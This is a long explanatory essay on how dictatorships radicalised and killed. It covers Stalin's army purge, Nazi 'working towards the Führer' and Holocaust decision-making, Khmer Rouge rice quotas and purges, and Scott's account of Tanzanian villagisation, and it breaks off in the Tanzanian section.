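Stalin's beliefs are hard to study directly. He left no memoirs and most of the records are closed, as Konstantin Sonin told the Harris School of Public Policy (2025). *The Anatomy of the Great Terror* (2025) therefore looks for clues in the choice of victims in the Red Army. Zakharov and Sonin collected biographies of about 1,860 officers who held the rank of general or its equivalent in 1936. The government executed at least 780 of them. The danger increased with rank, and 97 of the 113 corps commanders were executed, were sent to camps or died before sentencing.

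The army purge became much more intense in the spring of 1937. In June the government executed Marshal Mikhail Tukhachevsky, the deputy defence minister, for supposedly leading a military plot. Historians disagree about whether Stalin believed in the plot. Zakharov and Sonin reasoned that the pattern of arrests should help to show whether he did. A ruler might, for example, face twelve generals in a circle, each with ties to the officers near him, and be able to arrest four. If he knows one of them is plotting, he should arrest that general and the people closest to him. If he has no specific information but fears a plot could form, he does better to arrest every third general and so break up the network.

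The actual arrests looked more like the second pattern. Many of Tukhachevsky's former subordinates survived, and officers were not much more likely to fall victim if a superior or subordinate had. Zakharov and Sonin conclude that Stalin was trying to prevent future coups, not responding to a known one. The pattern is good evidence against a hunt for members of a specific plot around Tukhachevsky, but Stalin may still have believed in a wider conspiracy whose members he could not identify.

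They also found that, among officers of the same rank and similar background, younger ones were more likely to become victims. They reason that a man who reached high rank early was probably more able, and so more dangerous to Stalin. Younger men might also have seemed more likely to rebel, whatever their ability. But the army tended to promote younger officers in 1941–42, when it badly needed good commanders after the German invasion, which suggests that younger officers were indeed more able.

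These correlations can't show how much better the army would have fought if the officers who were killed had still been in command. Still, many historians count the purge among the main reasons for the Soviet defeats of 1941. In trying to remove people who might help an invader, Stalin had killed some of the officers best able to defend the country.

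## How did Nazi policy grow more extreme without detailed orders?

In February 1934, a year after Adolf Hitler became chancellor, a senior agriculture official named Werner Willikens told colleagues from all over Germany not to wait for instructions. He said Hitler could hardly order everything he wanted from above, so "it is the duty of everybody to try to work towards the Führer" (the leader). He added that officials would soon notice if they had guessed Hitler's wishes wrong, and that their work might one day become law if they had guessed right.

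Soviet police chiefs who wanted to shoot more people than their limit allowed were supposed to ask Moscow for a higher number, but German officials often had no number, only a general idea of what Hitler wanted. In *Working Towards the Führer* (1993), Ian Kershaw used Willikens's phrase to explain how such a government could become steadily more violent.

### How officials worked towards the Führer

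Hitler did little of the ordinary work of governing. One of his former adjutants recalled that he usually appeared shortly before lunch, disliked reading documents and thought many problems would sort themselves out if nobody interfered. By early 1938 his ministers no longer met as a cabinet. That October Hans Lammers, whose job was to keep Hitler in touch with the ministries, had not given him a full report for almost seven weeks and had to plead for an appointment.

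In outline, Kershaw's explanation of how policy grew more extreme under such a ruler is this:

1. Hitler announced broad aims, such as removing the Jews from Germany and winning an empire in the east, but seldom said how to achieve them.
2. Ministries, party offices, special commissioners and the SS, Heinrich Himmler's organisation of police and camp guards, claimed parts of the same task. No cabinet or committee settled their disputes.
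3. Each tried to win by proposing what it thought Hitler would like. Success could bring promotion, money and a bigger organisation.
4. Hitler usually waited to see who came out on top, and then gave his approval. He rarely objected to harshness unless it caused him political trouble.
5. Once a measure had his approval, the next ambitious official could go further.

If officials lose nothing by being too cruel but may lose out by being too mild, cruelty is the safer guess. People did not have to share Hitler's aims to help advance them. Kershaw's examples include business owners who questioned a competitor's "Aryan" ancestry and people who settled quarrels by denouncing their neighbours to the Gestapo, the secret police.

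Willikens's routine speech can't show how a whole government worked. The theory also leaves Hitler with a large role, because officials knew what kind of proposal he would welcome and would have competed to be moderate if that had pleased him.

### Was Hitler a weak dictator?

The German historian Hans Mommsen had already described a similar process, which he called cumulative radicalisation, in the 1970s. As Kershaw (1995) explains in *The concept of "cumulative radicalisation"*, forces inside the regime pushed one another into ever harsher measures, and turning back became increasingly difficult.

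Mommsen put more weight on the rivalry and less on Hitler. In *An Interview With Prof. Hans Mommsen* (Gordon, Morris Reich and Goldberg, 1997), he explained why the rivalry did so much harm to Jews. After 1933 the party's radicals had little say in most areas of policy because powerful interests could block them. No such interest protected the Jews, and Hitler prevented the courts from punishing violent antisemites. Persecution was therefore one of the few policies that frustrated party members could still advance. Mommsen thought that even within the party, perhaps 10 to 12 percent were radical racists.

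One of his examples is the pogrom of November 1938, when Nazis attacked Jews, synagogues and shops across Germany. Several groups wanted different things from the persecution:

- Local party branches were short of money and wanted Jewish property. They had just watched party members in Vienna take over about 8,000 Jewish shops and small businesses.
- Hermann Göring, who ran the economic plan for rearmament, wanted foreign currency to buy raw materials.
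- Himmler and his deputy, Reinhard Heydrich, wanted Jews to emigrate.

In October the Gestapo tried to force about 16,000 Polish Jews across the border, but Polish officials refused to let them in. Soon afterwards Herschel Grynszpan, whose parents were among those Jews, shot a German diplomat in Paris. The propaganda minister, Joseph Goebbels, used the diplomat's death to start the pogrom. After the pogrom, the rivals still disagreed about much but agreed to exclude Jews completely from the economy. Heydrich gained control of Jewish policy, while the party got little of the property.

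Each of these groups had a practical reason for its demand, and the compromise was harsher than existing policy. Mommsen also emphasized Hitler's public silence about the pogrom, but this is weaker evidence because, as Kershaw points out, Goebbels's diary makes clear that Hitler approved the most radical measures in private.

In 1966, Mommsen called Hitler a "weak dictator" in some respects. He later explained this to Brookman (1996) in *Heirs to a contested past*: "He had unlimited power, but that doesn't necessarily mean he made strong decisions." In 1942, for example, Hans Frank, who governed the part of occupied Poland called the General Government, complained that Himmler was taking Jewish workers out of the arms factories. Hitler told Frank to settle it with Himmler.

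Kershaw agrees that Hitler avoided taking sides, but he attributes this to Hitler's strength. Hitler's followers believed he was infallible, and he protected that belief by staying out of disputes he might misjudge. Kershaw also cites research by Dieter Rebentisch, who found that Hitler intervened in civilian affairs far more often than historians had thought. He usually did so after a favoured Nazi leader had given him a one-sided account of the problem. A ruler like that may be easy to manipulate, but he isn't too weak to stop his subordinates.

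### The killing of disabled children

Early in 1939 the parents of a severely disabled baby asked Hitler to let doctors kill the child. Hitler sent his own doctor, Karl Brandt, who told the doctors there that they could. Hitler then authorised Brandt and Philipp Bouhler to handle similar cases in the same way. Bouhler ran the Chancellery of the Führer, a party office that dealt with letters and petitions to Hitler. The office was fairly minor until a secret killing programme made it important.

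In August 1939 the interior ministry told doctors and midwives to report babies and small children with certain disabilities. Three medical experts read the reports and decided which children should die, without examining any of them. Historians estimate that the programme killed at least 5,000 children.

This fits Kershaw's theory well, because a request came from below, Hitler approved it, and an ambitious office turned one case into a system. But much of what historians know about the petition comes from postwar accounts by Brandt and others, who had good reason to present the killing as a response to parents' wishes. Brandt also testified that Hitler had spoken in 1935 of introducing such killing once there was a war. If so, the petition gave Hitler an opportunity to do what he already had in mind.

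Doctors also had their own ideas. Just before Hitler took power, the German doctors' association proposed a law on voluntary sterilisation. The government's law of July 1933 made sterilisation compulsory. When the killing spread to adults, psychiatrists sat on the planning committees, reported their own patients and coordinated their transfer to gas chambers at six institutions, according to *Psychiatry during the Nazi era*.

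Hitler refused to issue a law or decree for this programme and instead signed a few lines on his private headed paper. The programme had killed more than 70,000 people by the time he halted the gassing in August 1941. The regime's officials could devise and run a programme of mass murder largely by themselves, but they still wanted the note as proof that Hitler had agreed to it.

### Regional leaders compete

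Germany conquered Poland in 1939 and annexed its western provinces. Hitler said he asked only that the Gauleiter, or regional party leaders, in the east be able to report after ten years that their territories were completely German. Two of them, Albert Forster in West Prussia and Arthur Greiser in the neighbouring Warthegau, competed to reach this goal first.

Greiser relied more on expulsion, while Forster registered large numbers of Poles as Germans with little checking, which infuriated Greiser and Himmler. This was a typical case of Goodhart's law, since Forster improved his figure by changing whom he counted. Competition could thus lead officials to cheat instead of becoming more violent, but Nazi racial doctrine ruled out reclassifying most Jews.

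The SS was also expelling Poles and Jews to make room for ethnic Germans it was bringing in from the Baltic states and eastern Poland. Mommsen told Gordon and colleagues that Adolf Eichmann, who organised deportations for the SS, at first spent about 80 percent of his time on resettlement and only 10 percent on the "Jewish Question". Greiser wanted to send the Warthegau's Jews east into the General Government, but Frank did not want them either. Meanwhile, the authorities had shut the Jews of Łódź, the region's largest city, in a ghetto without enough food.

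In July 1941 Rolf-Heinz Höppner, an SS officer in the Warthegau, wrote to Eichmann with proposals for dealing with a food shortage that the SS and the local administration had themselves created. He asked whether using some quick-acting agent to kill Jews who could not work would be more humane than letting them starve. He suggested putting the others in a labour camp and sterilising the women of childbearing age. He admitted that some of this sounded fantastic, but thought it completely feasible (Aly, 1997, *December 12, 1941*).

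Gauleiter inside Germany were also pressing to have the Jews in their regions deported. Hitler agreed in mid-September 1941, and from 15 October trains took Jews from Germany to Łódź, Riga, Kaunas and Minsk. A Gauleiter who made his region "free of Jews" was sending them to another official's overcrowded ghetto. On 8 December the SS began killing Jews from the Warthegau in gas vans at Chełmno, near Łódź. The first victims were to be 100,000 people whom officials had judged unfit for work.

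In May 1942 Greiser proposed killing 35,000 Poles with incurable tuberculosis. Other officials objected that the killings would be hard to keep secret and would cause unrest. They thought someone should consult Hitler. Greiser replied that he saw no need, because Hitler had already told him to deal with the Jews according to his own judgement.

If Greiser was telling the truth, his letter is unusually direct evidence for Kershaw's theory, because he treated Hitler's broad permission to kill one group as permission to kill another. But Greiser liked to boast of his closeness to Hitler. The objections also show that other officials did not assume that Hitler approved of every radical proposal.

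### When did Hitler decide to kill all of Europe's Jews?

Historians have proposed several turning points:

| Date | What was happening |
|---|---|
| March 1941 | Hitler was preparing to invade the Soviet Union and planned a war of annihilation |
| July 1941 | Victory there seemed close, and Göring told Heydrich to prepare an overall "solution" |
| September–October 1941 | Hitler approved the deportation of Jews from Germany |
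| 12 December 1941 | Hitler spoke to party leaders after declaring war on the United States |
| April 1942 | Eichmann had inspected the killing facilities in occupied Poland |

Some historians think Hitler never made one single decision to murder all of Europe's Jews, according to Chemins de mémoire's *The Wannsee Conference*. But the National WWII Museum's *Coordinating the Destruction of an Entire People* says he had ordered the murders before the Wannsee conference of January 1942, though nobody knows exactly when.

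Christian Gerlach argued that Hitler decided to murder all of Europe's Jews by 12 December 1941, the date he defends in English in *The Wannsee Conference, the Fate of German Jews, and Hitler's Decision* (1998). Aly describes his reasoning. In November, Heydrich invited officials to a conference on 9 December to discuss practical problems with deporting German Jews. He postponed it on 8 December, the day after Japan attacked Pearl Harbor. On 12 December, Hitler addressed about 50 senior party leaders in his private rooms. Goebbels wrote in his diary that Hitler had decided "to make a clean sweep" of the Jewish question, and that the annihilation of the Jews must follow now that the world war had come. Frank recorded almost the same message. By the time the conference met at Wannsee on 20 January 1942, its subject had widened from German Jews to the Jews of all Europe.

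This evidence shows what Hitler told his followers more clearly than it shows when he decided to murder the Jews. He had publicly threatened them with destruction in January 1939, and his speech that Goebbels recorded may have repeated an earlier decision. By the time of that speech, German forces and their helpers had already murdered about a million Jews. In the occupied Soviet Union they had begun with able-bodied men, and since August 1941 they had also been killing women, children and old people.

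Mommsen rejected Gerlach's argument and leaned towards a date in the following April. He emphasised the initiative of Odilo Globocnik, the SS leader in the Polish city of Lublin, who pushed ahead with killing before the central offices in Berlin joined in. The history of the Bełżec death camp gives some support to the view that the killing expanded gradually. According to Aly, the camp's first gas chambers could kill 500 people a day. At that rate, it would have needed more than ten years to kill the roughly two million Jews in the General Government. The SS used the camp for six weeks in the spring of 1942, closed it, and within four weeks had enlarged its capacity to 2,000 people a day.

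However, a request from Minsk shows that subordinates' initiative had limits. On 16 December 1941 the German commissioner there asked for official permission to kill Jews deported from Germany. He had no scruples about killing eastern European Jews, whom he called "bestial hordes", but he would not take responsibility for killing people from what he considered his own culture. Aly concludes that Hitler approved what subordinates had begun in many places, which gave them the certainty they needed to plan further. That seems right, and it means Hitler's approval was much more than a formality.

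### How fast was the killing in 1942?

The largest campaign that followed was Operation Reinhard, the murder of the Jews of the General Government, mostly in the camps of Bełżec, Sobibór and Treblinka. The Nazis destroyed most of the records, but in *Quantifying the Holocaust* (2019), the mathematical biologist Lewi Stone reconstructed the speed of the killing from data on 480 train deportations from 393 Polish towns and ghettos.

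The historian Yitzhak Arad had listed the date, origin, destination and number of victims for these deportations in a 1987 book. The guards killed almost everyone within hours of arrival, so the number of people on each train gives a good estimate of deaths on a particular day. Stone added figures for Auschwitz and for mass shootings.

He found that the Nazis murdered about 1.47 million Jews in roughly 100 days between August and October 1942, or 14,700 a day. That was more than a quarter of all the Jews killed during the war. Historians had usually worked with yearly totals, which hid the surge.

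Gerlach said in the BuzzFeed News article *The Nazis Killed 25% Of The Holocaust's Victims In Just Three Months* that Stone's estimate was too high and that the train data relied too much on survivors' testimony. He cited a German telegram that the British intercepted during the war, which implied about 1.32 million deaths in Operation Reinhard rather than Stone's 1.7 million. He argued that the SS men who organised the killing had no reason to understate their results. But even if all of Stone's figures were too high in the same proportion, the Nazis would still have killed about 11,400 people a day at the peak.

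Stone also compared his result with the Rwandan genocide of 1994, which he put at 8,000 deaths a day. Tammes (2022), in *An Epidemiological Perspective on the Investigation of Genocide*, answered that a daily total partly reflects the size of the group under attack. After allowing for this, he found that Tutsi in Rwanda died at about 1.8 times the rate of Jews during the three worst months of 1942. This adjustment affects how the two genocides compare, but it does not change Stone's finding about how suddenly the Nazi killing accelerated.

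The surge in killing followed instructions from the top. In July 1942 Himmler ordered that almost every Jew in the General Government be killed by the end of the year, according to Live Science's *1.32 Million Jews Were Killed in Just Three Months During the Holocaust*. An SS officer recorded that Hitler had "ordered all action speeded up", as Stone told Scientific American in *A Biologist Reconstructs the Grotesque Efficiency of the Nazis' Killing Machine*. Rivalry between officials may help explain how the regime came to choose extermination, but by this stage its leaders were setting deadlines and the railways were running trains to meet them. The killing slowed when few Jews remained alive in the area.

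### Does this explanation excuse the people involved?

Ulrich Herbert, Dan Diner and Nicolas Berg have objected that accounts like Mommsen's remove personal responsibility. If rivalry, disorder and self-made emergencies caused the murders, it can seem as if nobody decided to commit them. Herbert's biography of Werner Best, a lawyer who helped build up the Gestapo, describes him as both an efficient administrator and a convinced racist. When men like Best worked towards the Führer, they were also pursuing something they wanted themselves.

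Mommsen mentioned this criticism in *Changing Historical Perspectives on the Nazi Dictatorship* (2009) and called the approach replacing his own "rather moralist". He had answered more fully in the earlier interviews, saying that many Germans after the war found it comforting to think that Hitler was the main culprit and had seduced everyone else. Mommsen blamed far more people, including Himmler, Heydrich, Eichmann and Globocnik as well as leading generals and diplomats. He also thought that anyone who wanted to prevent another genocide should focus more on the collapse of law and institutions than on ideology, because every violent ruler can find an ideology to justify himself.

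This answers the charge that he was making excuses for Germans in general. It does not fully answer Herbert, because naming more culprits does not explain why they acted as they did. Mommsen had a stronger case against Daniel Goldhagen, whose *Hitler's Willing Executioners* (1996) attributed the Holocaust to a murderous antisemitism widespread among Germans. Mommsen replied that antisemitism had been no weaker in France or eastern Europe, and that it played little part in the Nazis' election campaigns of 1930–32. But what voters believed in 1932 is weak evidence of what the SS officers who later organised the killing believed. Mommsen noted that Eichmann carried on after Himmler tried to stop the murders late in 1944, and took this as a sign that the programme had acquired its own momentum. But Eichmann could also have carried on because he believed in it.

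Historians have never found a written order from Hitler to kill the Jews, and Mommsen thought Hitler never gave one. The missing document is weak evidence for Mommsen's view, since Hitler usually gave instructions orally and took care to keep his name away from the murders. Surviving letters and diaries support Kershaw's version better than Mommsen's. Höppner, Greiser and Globocnik did not need Hitler to suggest killing to them, but Bouhler's office, the commissioner in Minsk and even Greiser relied on permission that only Hitler could give.

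## How were rice targets and political killing connected in Cambodia?

Khmer Rouge officials in Cambodia knew that their leaders wanted three tons of rice from every hectare, whereas Nazi officials often had to guess what Hitler wanted. The Khmer Rouge killed some of its officials for missing the rice target or for saying it was impossible.

The Khmer Rouge, a communist movement led by Pol Pot, won a five-year civil war in April 1975. Within days they drove perhaps two million people out of Phnom Penh and other towns and put them to work on the land (Dy, *A History of Democratic Kampuchea*, 2007). They abolished money, markets and private property. They distinguished between "base people", who had lived in Khmer Rouge areas during the war, and "new people", who had lived under the defeated government. New people got the worst food, housing and work.

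### Three tons per hectare

*Kampuchea-China Economic Relations as Indicated by Official Democratic Kampuchea Records* (Heder and Pheana, 2026) describes a secret meeting in May 1975 at which party leaders decided that Cambodia should have modern farming within five to ten years and an industrial economy within 15 to 20. They wanted to do this without depending on other countries, so they needed something to sell, and rice was the obvious product. They called the programme the Super Great Leap Forward, although China's Great Leap had ended in famine about fifteen years earlier.

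The Khmer Rouge's draft Four-Year Plan of August 1976 set a target of three tons of unhusked rice per hectare as a national average. Farmers had averaged about 1.1 tons in 1965 and 1.3 tons in 1968–69. DeFalco notes in *Justice and Starvation in Cambodia* that the country's yield was still only about 2.5 tons in 2006, after more than a decade of peace and heavy investment.

Most farmers grew one crop a year, in the rainy season. The leaders wanted a second crop wherever the land was good enough, and Pol Pot expected six or seven tons per hectare from land that produced two. The US Holocaust Memorial Museum's *Forced Labor and Collectivization* compares this to creating another entire national harvest.

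A second crop needs water in the dry season, so the government made people dig reservoirs and canals by hand, often for ten to fourteen hours a day. Khieu Samphan, one of the top leaders, said in 1977 that it did not matter if the dams lasted only five or ten years. By the mid-1980s, according to one estimate, 70 to 80 percent of the irrigation works were useless. Workers in many areas also rebuilt irregular fields as one-hectare squares, which made it easy for the leaders to calculate the rice each zone owed, but the new banks often blocked existing water channels.

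*The Khmer Rouge Regime* (2013), from the Documentation Center of Cambodia (DC-Cam), reproduces the plan's national figures. The center keeps many of the regime's records.

| | 1977 | 1978 | 1979 | 1980 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harvest (million tons, unhusked) | 5.6 | 6.3 | 7.0 | 7.7 |
| Use inside Cambodia (million tons, unhusked) | 3.3 | 3.6 | 3.9 | 4.1 |
| Exports (million tons, husked) | 1.3 | 1.6 | 1.8 | 2.1 |
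| Export income ($ million) | 277 | 325 | 368 | 424 |

The leaders expected rice to bring in about $1.39 billion over four years, or 90 percent of their foreign currency earnings. They planned to spend the money on machinery, fuel and factories. The best national harvest before the war had been about 3.8 million tons.

The party never formally issued the plan. By December 1976 its leaders were convinced that enemies inside the party were working to defeat them. But they had already made three tons of rice per hectare the goal for 1976, and they kept demanding it from the zones, the country's largest administrative regions.

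### What the target meant for one zone

The Northwest Zone was Cambodia's main rice region. In September 1975, government radio said people there were farming 400,000 hectares. The calculation below assumes a population of 1.5 million and applies the national plan's export share to the zone.

1. At three tons per hectare, the Northwest would harvest 1.2 million tons of unhusked rice.
2. The planners expected about 41 percent of the national harvest in 1977 to be surplus. The same share of the Northwest's harvest would be roughly 500,000 tons.
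3. After delivering that, the zone would have 700,000 tons, or 1.28 kilograms per person per day. This would cover the official ration of 0.85 kilograms and leave plenty for seed and reserves.
4. However, the leaders set deliveries as a fixed tonnage and not as a share of the actual harvest. The zone would owe 500,000 tons even if it grew much less.

| Actual yield (tons per hectare) | Harvest (tons) | Left per person per day after a fixed delivery of 500,000 tons | Left per person per day if the state took the same share of the actual harvest |
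|---|---|---|---|
| 3.0 | 1,200,000 | 1.28 kg | 1.28 kg |
| 2.0 | 800,000 | 0.55 kg | 0.85 kg |
| 1.5 | 600,000 | 0.18 kg | 0.64 kg |
| 1.25 | 500,000 | Nothing | 0.53 kg |

The bottom row is close to what farmers in the zone's two provinces achieved in 1960–61. Seed also has to come out of the amounts left, and husking removes about 40 percent of the weight. The official ration was probably unhusked rice too, so it would have provided about half a kilogram of edible rice a day, compared with the 600 grams that Cambodians ate before the war.

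The assumed delivery may be too low, since DeFalco writes that the leaders wanted 30 percent of the country's export rice to come from the Northwest, which would have been about 690,000 tons in 1977. As in China, actual deliveries must have fallen short of the target in a bad year.

The leaders also sent between 500,000 and 800,000 new people to the Northwest Zone. In a September 1975 document, the party had presented such transfers as a way to relieve hunger, because it expected only one ton of rice per hectare in a crowded area near Phnom Penh but three or four in the Northwest. The new arrivals needed food and shelter immediately, but the places that received them had little of either.

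### From missed targets to S-21

Districts that reported meeting the target could win a red flag. DC-Cam's *Honorary Red Flag Letter to the Central Committee, 1977* praises three districts with poor soil for pursuing the three-ton plan and sending a large amount of rice to the state. Officials who reported a shortfall risked arrest. As in China, they were often safest exaggerating the harvest and taking villagers' food to complete the delivery. The leaders recorded how much rice each zone delivered, but nobody systematically checked whether people received their rations. Survivors commonly remember being given two small ladles of watery gruel a day.

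Villagers could not legally make up the difference. The party banned private gardens, private cooking and gathering wild food, and by early 1977 it had made communal eating compulsory throughout the country. Hungry people therefore risked punishment for fishing or foraging near their own villages.

In mid-1976 Ieng Thirith, the minister for social affairs, inspected the Northwest Zone. She later told the journalist Elizabeth Becker that she had seen homeless people working in the fields while ill with diarrhoea and malaria. Pol Pot's instructions exempted old people, small children and pregnant or nursing women from field work, but she saw them working there too. She concluded that enemy "agents had got into our ranks" and were disobeying the party while pretending to follow it. The leaders then purged the zone's officials, and interrogators tortured them into confessing that they had sabotaged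 the rice crop.

Many of these confessions came from S-21, a secret prison in Phnom Penh for suspected traitors, including party members. It held at least 12,272 people, and its staff killed almost all of them. One prisoner was Mok Heng, a district official responsible for sending rice to the leadership. The police arrested him in March 1977. He confessed to causing hunger by letting people from the towns stay at home and eat, which supposedly angered the base people so much that they worked less.

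Hu Nim, the propaganda minister, also died at S-21. In his confession, he said that Nhim Ros, the party secretary of the Northwest, had complained that the leadership wanted four tons per hectare from the zone's best areas but would not provide tractors or fuel. The confession shows that the interrogators treated an accurate objection to the target as evidence of treason, though it can't prove that Nhim made the objection, because it was extracted by torture. The leaders later purged Nhim too.

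Officials could also treat complaints about hunger as the work of enemies. Ke Pauk, who took over the North Zone in 1976, reported to Phnom Penh that "the enemy" opposed the cooperatives and new dikes and complained about starvation. He had already arrested former cooperative chiefs. His predecessor, Koy Thuon, died at the S-21 prison in 1977. Nuon Chea, Pol Pot's deputy, said in 1978 that where living conditions were poor, the party gave local officials instructions, and "when nothing changed, we realized something was wrong." The party then investigated the officials' backgrounds.

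The purges disrupted farming and reduced production, which made further shortages more likely. They also removed officials who might have asked for a lower target. Like the Soviet police, the interrogators made prisoners name accomplices.

But the killing began before any rice target was missed. The Khmer Rouge executed soldiers and civil servants of the defeated government soon after taking power. In August 1975, before anyone had harvested a crop under the three-ton target, the party's youth magazine told members to find and "smash" hidden enemies. The regime also killed members of the Cham, Vietnamese and Chinese minorities. The shortages later gave the leaders new reasons to suspect people and new crimes to accuse them of.

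### How much rice did Cambodia export?

Witnesses, including former Khmer Rouge officials, described large quantities of rice leaving the countryside. A former warehouse official told a court that his site kept four or five mills running constantly to fill export orders and never sent rice back to the provinces. DeFalco concludes that the government exported large quantities of rice while thousands starved, but he found no surviving document that gives the total amount.

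In June 2026 DC-Cam published Heder and Pheana's study of the regime's trade with China. Its first part, mainly about 1975, also includes official Chinese trade figures for later years. The figures cover all goods, and Heder and Pheana have not found a breakdown by product. The middle row below shows how much rice China could have bought at the $200 a ton the planners expected if it had bought nothing else.

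| | 1976 | 1977 | 1978 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All Cambodian exports to China ($ million) | 4.2 | 12.3 | 22.0 |
| Equivalent in husked rice (tons) | 21,000 | 62,000 | 110,000 |
| Planned rice exports to all countries (tons) | – | 1,305,000 | 1,629,000 |

On these assumptions, rice exports to China in 1977 and 1978 were at most 6 percent of the planned total. They could have been larger if China paid less per ton. Cambodia also traded with other countries, and there are surviving records of a shipment of 5,000 tons to Madagascar and an offer of 50,000 tons to North Korea. But even three times the amounts in the table would be less than a fifth of the plan.

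At the pre-war ration, 62,000 tons would have fed about 280,000 people for a year. Exporting that much could have caused many deaths, but it can't explain hunger across almost the whole country. The leaders' demand for rice probably did more harm than the exports. Some of the rice that officials collected fed soldiers and party members, and some of the surplus may have existed only in reports. In January 1977, for instance, the radio announced that 150,000 tons were ready for export, more than twice the 1977 figure in the table.

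The exports did not make Cambodia self-reliant either. From 1976 to 1978 they covered only about a quarter of the value of Cambodia's imports from China. In 1975 the government had also secretly accepted about 60,500 tons of Chinese rice as a gift. The surviving distribution records suggest that this rice went to state institutions and the armed forces while the rest of the population had to feed itself.

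### How many people died?

DeFalco puts deaths from the famine at between 500,000 and 1.5 million, or roughly 10 to 20 percent of the population. This includes people who died of disease after hunger had weakened them. The demographers Ewa Tabeau and They Kheam reported to the Khmer Rouge tribunal that most estimates of deaths from all causes fall between 1.4 and 2.2 million. They attributed about half of these deaths to violence and the rest to living conditions.

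The division is uncertain because investigators have done very little forensic work on the mass graves. The categories also overlap. If a guard killed a starving person for taking rice from a field, the death was violent, but hunger had led to it.

Bad weather can't explain the famine. Floods and drought reduced Cambodia's harvest in 1977, but Vietnam, Laos, Thailand and Myanmar also had poor crops that year and did not suffer famine. Hunger was already severe in 1976, even though that November's rice crop was reportedly good compared with earlier years, according to Country Studies' *The Economy under the Khmer Rouge, 1975-79*.

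In 1979, after the Khmer Rouge lost power, Cambodia harvested only about 300,000 tons of rice, a third of what it needed, and foreign observers predicted that up to 2.5 million people could die. Some areas suffered famine, but on nothing like the predicted scale. People could again fish, forage and grow their own food, and the new government temporarily stopped taking rice from farmers. Foreign aid also helped, though little of it reached the countryside. This is strong evidence that the Khmer Rouge's restrictions and rice collections caused many deaths that a poor harvest alone would not have.

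The tribunal, which Cambodia set up with the United Nations, convicted the head of S-21 in 2010 and then Nuon Chea and Khieu Samphan in two trials. The second judgment, in 2018, found both leaders guilty of genocide against the Vietnamese minority and of crimes against humanity, including enslavement and deaths from the conditions at cooperatives and dam sites. The judges examined sites including Tram Kak, a district that had won a red flag in 1977. Nuon Chea died before the court decided his appeal, and in 2022 the judges upheld Khieu Samphan's convictions for genocide and crimes against humanity.

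### Were central orders or local commanders to blame?

Conditions varied widely. The East Zone had better rations and fewer executions than most places while Sao Phim ran it. Former leaders have used such differences to blame local officials for the famine, while former local officials say the leaders' quotas and bans left them no way to feed people. The historian Michael Vickery emphasised regional differences and the anger of poor peasants, whereas Ben Kiernan argued that Pol Pot's leadership steadily brought the regions under its control.

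Philip Short, a journalist and biographer of Pol Pot, told the tribunal that the leaders did not deliberately use starvation rations to control people. In his view, they failed to supervise local officials, who cut rations to meet the demand for rice. His account fits the lack of checks on food, but it does not make those officials mostly to blame, because the leaders had set the demand and made it dangerous to miss.

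One cooperative chief told a village forum in 2013 that he had raised the problem of hunger with the commune chief above him, who replied that saving rice for export mattered more, DC-Cam reports. The commune chief was repeating a national priority.

The leadership in Phnom Penh also caused some of the differences between regions. It gave the Northwest especially high targets and then sent it hundreds of thousands of people it could not feed, so severe hunger there is poor evidence that local officials were unusually cruel. In the East, the regional leader Sao Phim was able to make life better for a time, but the central leadership distrusted him, purged his zone and sent officers to arrest him. He shot himself before they arrived. Local officials could decide how strictly to enforce orders, but the leadership tended to kill lenient officials and promote strict ones.

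## Can state planning fail badly without mass terror?

In December 1973, Tanzania's president ordered everyone in the countryside to live in a village. Police and militia moved people who refused, and sometimes burned their houses. Farming suffered and the government had to import large amounts of food, but Tanzania had no mass famine and nothing like the Khmer Rouge's S-21 prison.

The political scientist James C. Scott made this one of the main cases in *Seeing Like a State* (1998), a book about why some ambitious plans to improve people's lives ended in disaster.

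### What governments lose when they simplify

A government has to find people before it can tax or conscript them, and it has to measure land before it can tax it. Over several centuries, governments therefore introduced permanent surnames, standard weights and land registers. Scott calls the result legibility, meaning that officials can learn what they need to know about a society from a distance.

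The first example in James C. Scott's *Seeing Like a State* is forestry. Early modern European rulers valued a forest almost entirely by the yearly revenue from its timber. That figure left out the leaves villagers fed to cattle, the bark they used for medicine, and most of the plants and animals. Foresters in Prussia and Saxony later began to remake the forests to fit this measure.

Simple plans also leave out practical knowledge that people can learn only from experience, which Scott calls by the Greek word *mētis*. A farmer may know which corner of a field floods and which bean grows well under bananas without ever writing it down. Factories depend on this kind of knowledge too. When workers protest by following every rule exactly, production almost stops, because the rules don't cover everything the workers normally do.

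Scott doesn't think simplification is harmful in itself, because the same records help governments control epidemics and give relief to the poor. He argues that a full disaster needs four conditions together:

1. *Administrative simplification* gives the government the means to reorganise society on a large scale.
2. *High modernism*, a strong confidence in redesigning society by scientific plan, makes leaders want to do it. Scott considers this a faith, because believers often don't test their plans and assume that a village or farm will work well if it looks orderly.
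3. *An authoritarian state* is willing to force the plan on people.
4. *A society too weak to resist* can't stop it. War, revolution, economic collapse or colonial rule may have weakened it.

In the chapter *Authoritarian High Modernism*, Scott counts only three conditions, because he treats the wish to reorganise society on a grand scale as high modernism itself. The two are hard to separate in practice.

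### From persuasion to compulsion

About eleven in twelve rural Tanzanians lived in scattered homesteads when the country became independent in 1961. Julius Nyerere, its first leader, told parliament in 1962 that the government could not give rural people schools, hospitals, clean water or tractors unless they moved into villages. In 1967 he added a socialist aim. People in *ujamaa* ("familyhood") villages would farm together to keep a class of rich farmers from forming.

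Nyerere insisted at first that people must join the villages by choice. But in the same statement he said it might sometimes be necessary to make farmers grow a certain crop until they saw that it was good for them. *Self-Reliance and the State* (Lal, 2014) describes how joining the villages became compulsory in 1973.

Earlier events in the remote Ruvuma area showed where the policy was heading. Young members of the ruling party started communal villages there on their own in 1960, and fifteen of the villages formed an association. The villages did almost exactly what Nyerere later asked for, and he held up one of them as an example. But when the government ordered each family to grow an acre of tobacco, the villagers protested that it was hard work for no profit. In 1968 the party, which preferred obedient villages to successful socialist ones, banned the association and seized its assets.

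In 1970 Nyerere gave officials fourteen months to move the whole population of Dodoma, a dry region that had suffered a famine the year before. The officials let people know that only those living in villages would get famine relief. Planning teams had one day to design each village.

The December 1973 order extended compulsion to the whole country and set a deadline of 1976. Officials believed a sudden move would break people's old habits and make them more willing to follow experts' advice.

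### Thirteen million people on paper

Mapolu's *Tanzania* gives the official figures for people living in the new villages. The averages below are the population divided by the number of villages.

| Year | Villages | People living in them | Average per village |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1970 | 1,956 | 531,000 | 271 |
| 1973 | 5,628 | 2,028,000 | 360 |
| 1975 | 6,384 | 9,150,000 | 1,433 |
| 1976 | 7,684 | 13,087,000 | 1,703 |

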